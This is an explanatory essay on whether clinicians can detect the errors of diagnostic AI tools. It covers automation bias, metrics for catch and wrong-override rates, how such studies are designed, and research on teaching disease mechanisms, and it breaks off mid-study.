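# Can clinicians catch the errors of diagnostic AI? Medical training, automation bias and human oversight

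## Diagnostic tools, medical training and the clinician's checking role

Diagnostic AI is software that flags findings, scores risk or proposes diagnoses for a clinician to accept or reject. By the end of 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,430 medical devices that use AI. Doctors can also consult large language models (LLMs), which produce text and can propose a diagnosis and explain it.

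Hospitals have good reason to want diagnostic AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, cites an estimate that diagnostic error kills or permanently disables about 795,000 people in the United States each year. Some tools have proved useful in large trials. In MASAI, a randomised Swedish breast-screening trial of more than 105,000 women, radiologists working with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram.

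Every tool is sometimes wrong, however, and hospitals and regulators count on the clinician to notice. Legal duties of human oversight rest on the same expectation. Medical training took shape long before these tools existed, and it is far from obvious that it equips doctors to catch the tools' errors.

### What the clinician sees

Tools differ in how much of the diagnostic work they present as finished, and this affects how a clinician can check them. The simplest output is a mark on an image, such as a box around a shadow on a chest X-ray or around a polyp on the live video of a colonoscopy. *21 CFR § 892.2070 ("Medical image analyzer")*, the FDA's rule for software that marks radiology images, reproduced in the online archive AGORA, covers products that point out breast lesions, lung nodules and tooth decay. It excludes software meant to replace the radiologist's review or to recommend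 a diagnosis. A clinician can check a mark by looking at the place it indicates, but catching a lesion the software missed is harder because the clinician has to search the rest of the image.

Other software assigns a category or score. For a lump on a mammogram, it might return a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale radiologists use to grade how suspicious a finding looks. The US rule for software that characterises possible cancers, eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, leaves every diagnostic and treatment decision to the clinical user. To check the software's category, the radiologist has to grade the lump independently and compare the two grades.

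An alert prompts a clinician to look at a patient or scan immediately. For example, software may message a stroke team that a brain artery appears blocked. Under the FDA definition of this class of imaging software, the clinician receives only the notification from the image analysis. Other alerts draw on patient records. Hundreds of US hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez points out that clinicians see such alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge from the bedside how well a model performs across a hospital. A doctor who catches one false alarm may therefore still not know that the tool performs poorly overall.

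Finally, an LLM can return a written diagnosis with reasons. Sánchez suggests that checking this diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one unaided, whereas checking a marked region requires only inspecting that region. This hypothesis is plausible, but no trial in the review tested it. The written reasons may not help much. In *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, which proposes a framework for how clinicians and AI should interact, Greengrass (2026) observes that a generated explanation may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. The clinician then has to verify both the diagnosis and the explanation.

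### The steps of catching an error

A hypothetical 60-year-old man has sudden, tearing chest pain that has spread to his back. A nurse records a much lower blood pressure in one arm than in the other. His electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity, shows changes typical of a heart attack. From the notes, an LLM outputs a diagnosis of heart attack, a paragraph of reasons, and a recommendation to give a blood thinner.

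In fact he has an aortic dissection, a tear in the inner lining of the main artery leaving the heart. Blood has forced its way into the artery's wall and narrowed two of its branches, one to an arm and one to the heart muscle, which explains the blood pressures and the ECG. A blood thinner could kill him. To catch the error, his doctor has to get through six steps, and she can fail at any of them.

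1. Attend to the case. If she reads the LLM's answer and skims the notes, she never sees the two blood pressures.
2. Form an independent view. The pressures help only if she draws up her own list of possible causes. With "heart attack" already on the screen, she may not bother.
3. Notice a conflict. She may know about dissection, and have both pressures in front of her, and still not register that a heart attack leaves the difference between the arms unexplained.
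4. Check it. A conflict shows that somebody is wrong, and it could be her. Measuring both arms again would be a real check. If she asks the LLM instead, and it attributes the difference to a badly fitted cuff, she has only checked the tool against itself.
5. Override. The second measurement confirms the difference, but the LLM has been right all month, and she gives the blood thinner anyway.
6. Reach the right answer. She rejects the heart attack and settles on a blood clot in the lung. The usual treatment for that is also a blood thinner, so the patient is no better off.

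Lack of knowledge would stop the doctor at the second step, but she can fail at the third even if she has all the knowledge she needs. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) describes earlier experiments in which people looked at all the information needed to expose a wrong recommendation and still followed the recommendation, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". Greengrass treats noticing and checking as metacognition, the supervision of one's own thinking. A doctor monitors her reasoning when she senses that the evidence does not fit, and controls it when she then verifies or reopens the question. Both monitoring and control can lapse under fatigue or a heavy workload.

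In practice the steps do not always come in this order, since many clinicians see the tool's answer before they have formed a view. Sánchez describes two extremes. In calibrated reliance, the clinician forms hypotheses first, treats the output as one more piece of evidence and checks any disagreement. In uncalibrated reliance, the output anchors the clinician's judgement, and she defers to the tool when they disagree.

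### How doctors learn to diagnose

Medical education traditionally begins with preclinical sciences such as anatomy, physiology, biochemistry and the study of disease processes. A student who learns that the arteries to the arms branch off the aorta close to the heart can work out why a tear in the aorta might lower the blood pressure in one arm. This knowledge should later help a doctor form an independent view and notice when a proposed diagnosis does not explain a finding.

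Students then go on clinical placements, where they take histories, examine patients and defend their list of possible diagnoses, the "differential diagnosis", to a senior doctor. They practise attending to a case and begin to build illness scripts, which are mental summaries of who gets a disease, what goes wrong in the body and how it presents. Not all schools separate science from patients in this way. Lyell and colleagues note that students in Australia learn patient and clinical content throughout the degree.

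After graduation, doctors enter residency, several years of supervised training in a specialty. Residents order tests, start and stop treatments, and answer to a senior doctor who can step in. Residency should prepare a doctor to investigate her doubts, act against a recommendation and reach a sound diagnosis. It should also improve her calibration, the match between her confidence and her accuracy, because she learns from supervisors and later test results when she was confident but wrong.

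Doctors with this training do not work out every case from mechanisms. Greengrass distinguishes three modes of reasoning: recognising a pattern, working through a branching scheme of causes, and generating hypotheses to test against the evidence. Pattern recognition is quick and often appropriate, but it can fail when a disease presents unusually, as when a torn aorta produces the ECG of a heart attack. Knowledge of mechanisms ought to help most in such cases, because a doctor can ask what could produce this combination of findings even if she has never seen it before.

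First-principles training means learning to diagnose from anatomy, physiology and disease mechanisms, and to list possible diagnoses without a tool. It is easy to confuse with seniority. A consultant may have treated thousands of heart attacks and very few dissections, and may have stopped thinking about the mechanism of either years ago. Greengrass writes that expertise makes reasoning more efficient without removing its weak points, and that overconfidence is not confined to beginners. An experiment that compares senior with junior doctors may therefore hint at the effect of first-principles training, but does not isolate it.

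AI-literacy training teaches how AI tools work, how they fail and how to question them. The physicians in one trial that Sánchez reviews had completed 20 hours of it. Such a course could warn the doctor in the example that an LLM can give persuasive reasons for a wrong answer, but it would not teach her what unequal blood pressures mean.

### Automation bias, complacency and the errors they produce

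Automation bias is giving automated advice more weight than the evidence warrants. For example, a doctor might hear that a mole has grown and bled but dismiss it because an app scored it as low-risk. Researchers first described this bias in aviation. In medicine, it is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal, according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*.

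Complacency is checking less because the tool is usually right, so a good tool can make its own rare mistakes harder to catch. For example, a radiologist in the last hour of a shift, with the phone ringing, might only glance at the unmarked X-rays because the software has missed nothing all week. According to that paper, people are least likely to catch an error in these same circumstances, when the system is generally reliable, they are doing several tasks at once and their shift is ending.

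A clinician makes a commission error by following a tool's wrong suggestion. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on LLMs in infectious-disease consultation, cites a study of ECGs that computers had misread as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the misreading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

Clinicians make an omission error when they miss something because the tool did not flag it. Lyell and colleagues measured these errors in prescribing, where software should alert doctors who order a dangerous drug. They asked 120 students in the last two years of Australian medical degrees to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated system, and each patient's list contained one harmful order. Students missed the harmful order in 49.1% of cases with no alert software running, and in 77.8% when the software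 was running but failed to flag it. The students had a drug reference within the system, and the researchers had told them that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check.

Students would have missed nearly half of the harmful orders without any software, so only the difference, about 29 percentage points, can be attributed to the faulty alerts. In each case, the software not only failed to warn about the dangerous drug but also raised a false alarm about a safe one, which may have drawn attention away from the dangerous drug. The participants were also students, and most of them rated their own knowledge of medicines as no better than fair.

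Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments available at the time and found complacency and automation bias in novices and experts alike. They concluded that simple practice did not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions could prevent automation bias. However, research on automation bias has come mostly from aviation and process control, so the conclusion may not apply to a doctor who has spent a decade learning how disease works.

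### The claim and what it requires

Much current advice on medical education assumes that a clinician who can reason from mechanisms without a diagnostic tool can tell when the tool is wrong. *Flight rules for clinical AI*, a paper that draws lessons for medicine from aviation, recommends that early training put independent reasoning first, and suggests that trainees might wait to use AI in clinical care until they have basic competence. An interviewee of the Association of American Medical Colleges similarly argued that trainees need to develop their own differential diagnosis before an AI presents one. Both are proposals about how to teach, and whether doctors taught this way catch more errors is an empirical question.

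For the claim to hold, the clinician must recognise enough of the tool's mistakes without rejecting too many of its correct answers. She does not have to be more accurate than the tool overall, but three other things must be true.

Clinicians need medical knowledge of their own to catch a diagnostic tool's errors. A doctor who never learned why an aortic dissection lowers the pressure in one arm has no basis for questioning a tool that confidently describes a heart attack. Two of the risks that Greengrass describes can keep trainees from acquiring this knowledge. In never-skilling, a trainee fails to build a skill because the tool did the work. In mis-skilling, she learns the tool's errors as if they were correct, so she sees nothing wrong when the tool repeats them.

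A doctor also has to use her knowledge when advice is in front of her. An examination taken without AI can show that she is able to diagnose a dissection, but not that she would think of one after reading an AI's answer. The prescribing experiment gives some reason to doubt that she would, because many students who would have spotted a harmful order without software evidently missed it when the software failed to flag it.

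Clinicians also have to retain this knowledge while using the tool routinely. Those who let software do the searching or reasoning every day get less practice at it and may lose the skill, which is called deskilling. The loss could be hard to see, because a doctor working with an accurate tool will go on getting good results even if her ability to diagnose without it has declined. She would depend on that ability when the tool is wrong.

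## Measuring whether a clinician catches a tool's errors

Judging a doctor's oversight of a diagnostic tool takes two rates. The catch rate, c, is the share of the tool's wrong outputs that she replaces with the right diagnosis. The wrong-override rate, f, is the share of its correct outputs that she replaces with a wrong diagnosis. Both are needed because a doctor who rejected every output would never accept an error from the tool, but would also lose all of its correct answers.

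### When oversight improves on the tool

Suppose a tool is right in a proportion a of cases. The clinician spoils a share f of these, which leaves a(1 − f) correct. The tool is wrong in the remaining 1 − a, and she rescues a share c of them. Adding the two gives:

final accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

The tool alone would score a. The clinician improves on it only if the errors she catches, (1 − a)c, outnumber the correct answers she spoils, af. In other words, she needs:

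c/f > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the number of correct outputs for every wrong one. It is 9 for a tool that is 90% accurate and 49 for one that is 98% accurate, so the standard for useful oversight rises steeply as tools become more accurate.

A hypothetical clinician catches 40% of a tool's errors and wrongly overrides 2% of its correct outputs, so c/f is 20. Over 1,000 cases with the 90% tool, she corrects 40 of its 100 errors and overrides 18 of its 900 correct answers. Together they reach 92.2% accuracy, better than the tool alone. With the 98% tool, she corrects 8 of 20 errors and overrides about 20 of 980 correct answers. Together they reach 96.8%, worse than the tool alone, even though her two rates are the same as before. She would break even with a tool that is just over 95% accurate.

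Real clinicians may do worse than this. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations and rejected about one in six of the correct ones. Even if every rejection of an incorrect recommendation had led to the right answer, c/f would be only 3, so oversight would help only if the tool were less than 75% accurate. These rates come from written cases and may not hold in a clinic, but they illustrate how rejecting even a small share of correct recommendations can cancel the benefit of catching errors.

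### Unequal costs and shared mistakes

The formula treats all errors as equally bad. In the example with the 98% tool, suppose the 8 errors the clinician corrects are all missed cancers and the 20 she introduces are all false alarms, which send healthy people for another scan. Her oversight lowers accuracy, but it is still worth having if a missed cancer does more than about two and a half times the harm of a false alarm. More generally, if a miss does k times as much harm as a false alarm, she needs only c/f > a/(k(1 − a)). If she instead dismisses a cancer that the tool had found, her error is the one weighted by k.

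The value of k depends on the decision. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* points out that when software checks pills before a pharmacist dispenses them, a false alarm causes a minor disruption, while a miss can put the wrong drug in the bottle. The harm from a miss is less clear for thyroid cancer. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, warn that some thyroid cancers would never become clinically important, and that finding more of them risks unnecessary biopsies and treatment. A doctor who finds such a cancer after the tool has missed it may do the patient no good.

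A clinician's accuracy when diagnosing alone can overstate c, because the tool's errors may fall on cases that are harder for her than the rest. If she is right 80% of the time, she may still recognise fewer than 80% of the tool's errors, since both may well miss a faint tumour hidden behind a rib. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025), Swedish doctors and medical students diagnosed middle-ear disease from photographs. Their unaided accuracy was 41% on the images the tool would later get wrong and 67% on the others, so they would have missed most of the tool's errors even if its advice had not influenced them.

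Conversely, a less accurate clinician can catch more of a tool's errors than a more accurate one if her mistakes differ from the tool's. Reasoning from disease mechanisms might raise the catch rate without making doctors more accurate overall, if it led them to fail on different cases from software that has learned patterns in images.

### Discrimination and distrust

A clinician can catch more of a tool's errors because she has become better at recognising them, or just because she overrides the tool more often. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish a signal from noise, separates these two explanations. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who supervise AI.

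When a clinician checks a diagnostic tool, the signal is an error by the tool. She scores a hit when she overrides a wrong output and a false alarm when she overrides a correct one. The false-alarm rate equals f. The hit rate can be higher than c, because a clinician may reject a wrong diagnosis and then choose another wrong one. When there are only two possible answers, the two rates are equal.

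The theory supposes that each output looks more or less suspicious to the clinician. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, so some correct outputs look worse than some wrong ones. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", measures how far apart the groups are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.02) is about −2.05. A d′ of zero means the clinician overrides correct and wrong outputs equally often. Her threshold, which is separate from d′, is how suspicious an output has to look before she overrides it.

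The invented clinician has a d′ of −0.25 − (−2.05), or 1.80. Suppose her hospital warns her that the tool is unreliable, and she lowers her threshold until she overrides 10% of its correct outputs. If suspicion follows bell curves of equal width, as the standard model assumes, she now catches 70% of the errors instead of 40%. Her d′ is still 1.80, because she has become more distrustful without getting better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. With the 90% tool, final accuracy falls from 92.2% to 88.0%, which is worse than using the tool alone. Researchers who counted only caught errors would wrongly conclude that the warning had helped.

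Suppose training raises her d′ to 2.5 and she still overrides only 2% of correct outputs. She catches 67% of the errors, nearly as many as the distrustful clinician, and final accuracy rises to 94.9%.

Some experimental evidence supports this distinction. *Interacting with fallible AI* describes four sub-experiments in which people classified images with advice from a mock AI. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, encouraging distrust of erroneous advice did not improve performance. This casts doubt on whether general disclaimers that a chatbot can make mistakes help, though the result comes from simple image tasks, not medical diagnosis.

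Medical knowledge could plausibly raise d′ because it lets clinicians use facts about the patient, such as unequal blood pressures, to judge whether the tool is right. But *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists inadequate training as one of several reasons people fail to notice such cues, along with poor interfaces, too little time, and lapses of attention and motivation.

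The threshold still matters, and the right one depends on the tool. With the 98% tool, the invented clinician should override only when she is almost certain it is wrong. If she cut her wrong overrides to 0.1%, she would catch only about 10% of the errors, but final accuracy would be 98.1%, slightly better than the tool alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar distinction by comparing people with an ideally rational decision-maker who faces the same task. It separates what people lose by following the AI too much or too little from what they lose by failing to tell when they should follow it. Better information about a tool's accuracy might correct the first problem, but the second requires better judgement of individual cases.

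### Recording changes of mind

When the tool and the clinician's final diagnosis are both wrong, the tool may have misled her, or she may have made the mistake before seeing its output. Researchers can tell which only if they record her initial diagnosis, the tool's output and her final diagnosis. Each can be right or wrong, so there are eight possible combinations.

| Initial diagnosis | Tool's output | Final diagnosis | What the clinician did |
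|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Kept her diagnosis against wrong advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Gave up a correct diagnosis after wrong advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Found the right answer despite a wrong start and wrong advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Stayed wrong, with no help from the tool |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Switched to correct advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Failed to take correct advice |
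| Right | Right | Wrong | Gave up a correct diagnosis that the tool supported |
| Right | Right | Right | Kept a correct diagnosis that the tool supported |

The catch rate is the share of cases in the first four rows that end in the right diagnosis. The wrong-override rate is the share of cases in the last four rows that end in a wrong diagnosis.

Many studies report only how often the clinician's final answer agrees with the tool's. That figure doesn't show how often the tool changed the clinician's mind. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) analysed two studies with similar rates of agreement. Radiologists reading knee scans agreed with a simulated tool in 71% of their final decisions, and orthopaedists looking for spinal fractures on X-rays agreed with theirs in 72%. But the radiologists had changed only 6% of their diagnoses after seeing the output, while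 the orthopaedists had changed 24%. Most of the radiologists' agreement came from cases in which they had already reached the tool's answer on their own. The X-ray study had only seven doctors and 12 images, but this problem with measuring agreement alone does not depend on the study's size.

Two better measures use cases where the clinician and the tool initially differ. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which the clinician keeps her diagnosis, out of those where she starts right and the tool is wrong. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share in which she switches to the correct diagnosis, out of those where she starts wrong and the tool is right. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) gives the formulas for both.

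Neither RSR nor RAIR is much use alone. A doctor who never looked at the tool would have an RSR of 100% and a RAIR of zero. The dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* kept 85.6% of their correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong, but they took correct advice in only 10% of the cases where they needed it. They seem to have stuck to their own diagnoses whatever the tool advised, so the 85.6% is weak evidence that they could detect its errors.

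The otitis media study used odds ratios that Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, had developed. Let H be the number of correct diagnoses that clinicians gave up after wrong advice, K the number they kept, and N the number of all decisions in the study. Then:

automation bias = [H/(N − H)] ÷ [K/(N − K)]

A companion ratio, "detrimental algorithmic aversion", compares the number of times clinicians failed to take correct advice with the number of times they switched to it. "Technological impact" divides the odds of an error without the tool by the odds with it, so a value above 1 means that clinicians made fewer errors with the tool.

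Clinicians can have an automation-bias ratio below 1 and still lose many correct diagnoses to wrong advice. At a ratio of exactly 1, they have given up as many correct diagnoses as they have kept. If they gave up 40 and kept 60 in a study of 1,000 decisions, the ratio would be about 0.65, even though they had given up 40% of the correct diagnoses that wrong advice contradicted. Hedman and colleagues concluded that wrong suggestions had not misled their most experienced doctors, whose ratio was 0.9. But on the images with wrong suggestions, those doctors' accuracy fell from 56% to 36% once they saw the tool's answer.

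Recording an initial diagnosis may inflate the catch rate, because it makes the clinician form an independent view, which she might not do in a clinic where the tool's answer is already on the screen. Some changes of diagnosis also have nothing to do with the advice, because people are inconsistent when they see the same difficult image twice. In the otitis media study, participants changed 284 correct diagnoses to wrong ones even though the tool had agreed with them.

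### Three comparisons

Studies of wrong advice often reach different conclusions because they compare different things.

Comparing clinicians' diagnoses after correct and wrong advice shows how much those diagnoses depend on the tool being right. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found that clinicians performed substantially worse when the AI was wrong. This gap does not prove that wrong advice did harm. If doctors score 60% alone, 80% with correct advice and 60% with wrong advice, the 20-percentage-point gap comes entirely from the benefit of correct advice. The gap may also arise because the cases with wrong advice were harder, unless researchers show everyone the same cases and vary only whether the advice is right.

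To find out whether wrong advice makes clinicians perform worse, researchers have to compare it with no advice, as the prescribing experiment with Australian students did. This comparison cannot show that people are especially vulnerable to wrong advice from machines. In *Do as AI say*, physicians at all levels of expertise often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice, whether it supposedly came from an AI or from another person.

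Testing whether medical training protects against wrong advice requires comparing trained and untrained clinicians. This subject needs that comparison most, and the other two cannot replace it. For example, Sánchez reviews a trial in which wrong LLM advice misled physicians with AI-literacy training, but a result from trained physicians alone cannot show whether they would have done even worse without the course.

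A good test would randomly assign clinicians to training or no training, then have both groups diagnose the same cases with correct advice, wrong advice and no advice. If the trained group caught more errors but also overrode more correct outputs, the training might only have made them distrust the tool. If their advantage was as large without the tool as with it, the training had probably made them better diagnosticians, which is still useful, but no more resistant to bad advice.

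### Limits of seeded-error experiments

Good tools are seldom wrong, which makes their errors hard to study. To observe 100 errors by a 98% accurate tool, researchers would need about 5,000 cases. Instead, they usually seed the output with many deliberate errors. The tool in the otitis media study was wrong on 3 of 21 images. The tools in the four medical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed were only 70% to 80% accurate, and in one of those studies a cardiologist also deliberately made 40% of the explanations incorrect or partly irrelevant.

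People notice when advice is this bad. Participants in *Interacting with fallible AI* trusted the mock AI less after its advice got worse, and their trust did not fully recover when the advice improved. A doctor who sees an error in every fifth case is likely to stay more alert than one who sees an error once a month. Laboratory catch rates and wrong-override rates may therefore both be too high for a reliable tool in daily use. Using either rate in the accuracy formula for a 98% accurate tool would mean guessing that it still applies.

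The absence of consequences could instead lower catch rates, because participants have less reason to check a diagnosis when nobody is harmed if they accept a wrong one. Casolin and colleagues describe experiments in which people engaged more with an AI's explanations when good performance earned a larger reward. Participants also have fewer ways to check. Those in the otitis media study saw each photograph for 30 seconds and could not test how the eardrum moved, which doctors normally need to do to identify fluid behind it. However, they did not have other patients waiting. It is unclear which of these differences matters most.

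Much of the wider research on reliance did not involve clinicians. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, and 20 of them used novices. Sánchez treats even simulated reading experiments with doctors as grounds for a hypothesis, not demonstrations. That seems right for the size of an effect, but such experiments are better evidence of its direction if researchers assign the advice at random. If doctors then do worse with wrong advice than with none on the same cases, the advice is probably the cause, though the loss in a hospital could be larger or smaller.

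## What learning disease mechanisms adds to diagnostic skill

A clinician can sometimes recognise a wrong diagnosis without understanding disease mechanisms. The doctor treating the man with chest pain might remember a patient with the same odd readings, or have memorised that a difference in blood pressure between the arms suggests a dissection. The case for first-principles training therefore depends on what understanding mechanisms adds to experience and memorised facts.

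### From causes to illness scripts

According to an influential theory by the Dutch researchers Henk Schmidt and Henny Boshuizen, doctors begin by reasoning through causes and gradually stop spelling them out. A student explains swollen ankles in heart failure step by step: the heart pumps too little blood, the kidneys retain salt and water, pressure builds up in the veins, and fluid seeps into the tissues. After she has seen many such patients, she condenses these steps into a single clinical concept, "volume overload", in a process called encapsulation. The concept joins the typical patient and symptoms in her illness script for heart failure. Kok, van Geel and colleagues (2017) explain in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Teaching Medical Image Interpretation* that, according to this theory, the science still underlies the script, but experts use that science only for difficult or unusual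 cases.

Interviews with people at different stages of training fit the first part of the theory. In *Diagnostic Reasoning across the Medical Education Continuum*, Smith, Hill and colleagues (2014) asked ten people at each of five levels, from premedical students to experienced faculty, how they would diagnose three causes of breathlessness. Students talked about "fluid buildup" in heart failure, while residents and faculty talked about "volume overload". Residents stated the most rules, about 12 per disease. Faculty stated 10 and tended instead to match the patient to a typical story.

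It is harder to establish that clinicians return to basic science in difficult cases. In Roberti, Roberti and colleagues (2015), *Development of clinical reasoning in an undergraduate medical program*, 40 Brazilian medical students discussed their reasoning in focus groups. Automatic recognition came up in 4 of 16 statements by third-year students and 11 of 14 by fifth-year students, but students in every year said they went back to basic science when a case was hard. People are not always good judges of how they think, so a comparison of actual performance is stronger evidence. Lisk, Agur and Woods (2016), in *Exploring cognitive integration of basic science and its effect on diagnostic reasoning*, cite a study in which junior residents and experienced clinicians worked through complex kidney problems. The experienced clinicians diagnosed better and gave more causal explanations, so they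 had evidently not discarded the science. But they had also seen more patients, so their explanations may not be what made them more accurate.

Other researchers put more emphasis on learning to recognise patterns from many examples. A doctor who has seen hundreds of shingles rashes can recognise the next one without thinking about the virus or the nerve it inhabits. Beeler, Ziegler and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of procedural and conceptual knowledge on visual learning*, point out that nobody needs concepts to learn a visual distinction. They cite a study that trained pigeons to sort breast-cancer images.

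The two accounts overlap, because the last stage of Schmidt's theory also involves remembered patients. *Using the Chief Complaint Driven Medical History* (Nierenberg, Jennings and Nair, 2020) reports the objection that recognition cannot be the whole of diagnosis, because most of the pattern is missing at the start of a consultation. A radiologist has the whole image in front of her, but a doctor with a breathless patient must first decide what to ask and which tests to order. Some analysis seems to help even with images. Kok and colleagues describe an experiment in which students learning to read ECGs did better when instructors told them both to trust a sense of familiarity and to check each feature carefully.

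### Teaching causes or teaching lists

In 2005, Nicole Woods, Lee Brooks and Geoffrey Norman published an early experiment on whether beginners diagnose a disease better if they learn why it produces its symptoms. Lisk and colleagues, whose team included Woods, summarise later research in which students learned neurological and rheumatological diseases. A week later, students who had learned the causes were more accurate than those who had learned only the symptoms. The proposed explanation, called "conceptual coherence", is that causes tie the symptoms together, so a student who has forgotten some symptoms can still judge which diagnosis makes sense.

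In *The Role of Basic Sciences in Diagnostic Oral Radiology*, Regehr, Pharoah and colleagues (2009) tested whether learning causes merely helps students organise a list of features. If so, any good method of organising the list should work as well. They taught 96 dental and dental hygiene students four jaw abnormalities that are easy to confuse on an X-ray. According to slides by Ernest Lam, one of the researchers, these included a dense bone island and sclerosing osteitis. One group learned how each disease develops, another learned its features with a structured method for analysing them, and a third learned only a list of features. The group that learned how the diseases develop diagnosed best, immediately and a week later.

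That result seems to rule out organisation alone as the explanation. But in a later experiment, Kok and colleagues reported that the structured method did less harm when students named a diagnosis before going through the features. Part of the original gap may therefore have come from making students analyse the X-ray before they had a first impression, rather than from their not knowing the causes.

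Lisk and colleagues randomly assigned 45 massage therapy students in Toronto to learn four hand conditions with or without the underlying anatomy and causes. One was Dupuytren's contracture, in which the fingers gradually bend towards the palm. The group taught the causes learned that a sheet of tissue in the palm thickens and shortens, which pulls the fingers down, and that sensation stays normal because the disease does not affect the nerves. The other group learned the same symptoms without the reasons and spent the extra time on who gets the disease and how doctors treat it.

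The students then diagnosed 15 written cases with pictures or video, choosing from the four conditions each time. They also picked out each condition's features from a list. A week later, they took both tests again with new cases. The final analysis included 43 students.

| Average score | Learned causes | Learned symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, same day | 73% | 58% |
| Diagnosis, one week later | 65% | 46% |
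| Memory for features, same day | 66% | 47% |
| Memory for features, one week later | 58% | 51% |

The students who had learned causes were clearly better at diagnosis, but it is less clear that learning causes slowed their forgetting, because most of the gap was already there on the first day. They had also scored higher before any teaching (48% compared with 39%), although chance could explain that difference. Lisk and colleagues stress that the groups no longer differed significantly in memory a week later, which suggests that the better diagnoses did not come from remembering more features. But with so few students, the study could easily have missed a real difference in memory.

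In a test more directly relevant to catching errors, Lisk and colleagues showed the students a picture of a hand, gave them the correct diagnosis and asked them to explain it to the patient. Students who had learned causes didn't openly discuss mechanisms, but they tended to mention a feature that set the condition apart from the other three, though they also included some incorrect features. The other group tended to mention a feature that several of the conditions shared. Knowing the distinguishing features is useful because a tool's wrong diagnosis will often share many features with the right one, and a clinician has to notice the feature that doesn't fit.

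This advantage was mostly absent when Beeler and colleagues taught medical students in Zurich to recognise melanoma. All 115 students in the analysis learned a three-point checklist for examining moles. About half also learned what happens in the skin to produce each warning sign, while the others summarised the checklist to fill the time. Everyone then practised on images. On the same day, the students given the explanations correctly classified 75% of the images they had already studied, compared with 69% for the others. The groups did not differ significantly on new images, or on either kind of image in a later test taken by 75 of the students. Beeler and colleagues cite another skin-cancer trial in which similar explanations did not improve retention.

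Knowing why melanoma produces an irregular pattern may not help anyone see that a pattern is irregular, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because dental X-rays are images too. Beeler and colleagues suggest that students in both groups may have worked out reasons for the checklist themselves, which would have made the groups more alike.

Explanations may have improved calibration a little. Some images appeared in every test without the answer. On these, students with only the checklist were overconfident throughout, while those with explanations were well calibrated after training. But both groups were overconfident about new images in the later test, and doctors using a diagnostic tool are nearly always looking at new images.

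These experiments also differ from medical school in that they taught a handful of look-alike diseases and explained each symptom as the student learned it. Beeler and colleagues describe a second dental experiment in which students diagnosed less accurately when they learned the biology separately from the X-ray features. Lisk and colleagues note that teaching science and clinical material side by side in a curriculum has not much improved students' ability to connect them. A doctor who studied physiology for two years before seeing patients may therefore have gained less from it than the experiments suggest.

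### Missing knowledge or biased thinking

A doctor may miss an aortic dissection because she knows too little about it, or because she knows enough but reasons badly. Researchers disagree about which is the more common source of diagnostic error. Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician, and others emphasise heuristics, mental shortcuts that usually work but sometimes bias a doctor towards the wrong answer. Geoffrey Norman and colleagues give more weight to gaps in knowledge. If Croskerry is right, doctors mainly need to watch how they think, whereas Norman's view suggests that they need to know more medicine.

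The evidence from hospitals appears to favour Croskerry, but diagnostic errors are hard to classify. *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* (Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues, 2020) cites a review of 100 diagnostic errors that attributed only about 3% to missing knowledge. The reviewers classed it as faulty reasoning when a doctor diagnosed sepsis because of a high white-cell count, although the count was stable and the patient had a bone-marrow disease. But the doctor might have known of the disease without knowing that it could raise the count, and it is very hard to tell afterwards whether the doctor lacked that knowledge or reasoned badly.

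*'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues, 2020) reports that courses on cognitive bias can make doctors more aware of it but have not changed error rates where researchers measured them. This is stronger evidence against the courses than against Croskerry's view of cognitive bias, since a bias can cause errors even if nobody knows how to train doctors out of it.

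Mamede and colleagues instead tried teaching knowledge to reduce availability bias, the tendency to favour a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind. They randomly assigned 91 second-year internal medicine residents at eight Brazilian teaching hospitals to a two-hour exercise on diseases that cause either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice. For each case, the residents listed findings for and against several diagnoses, identified those that distinguished one disease from another, and then compared their lists with those of experts.

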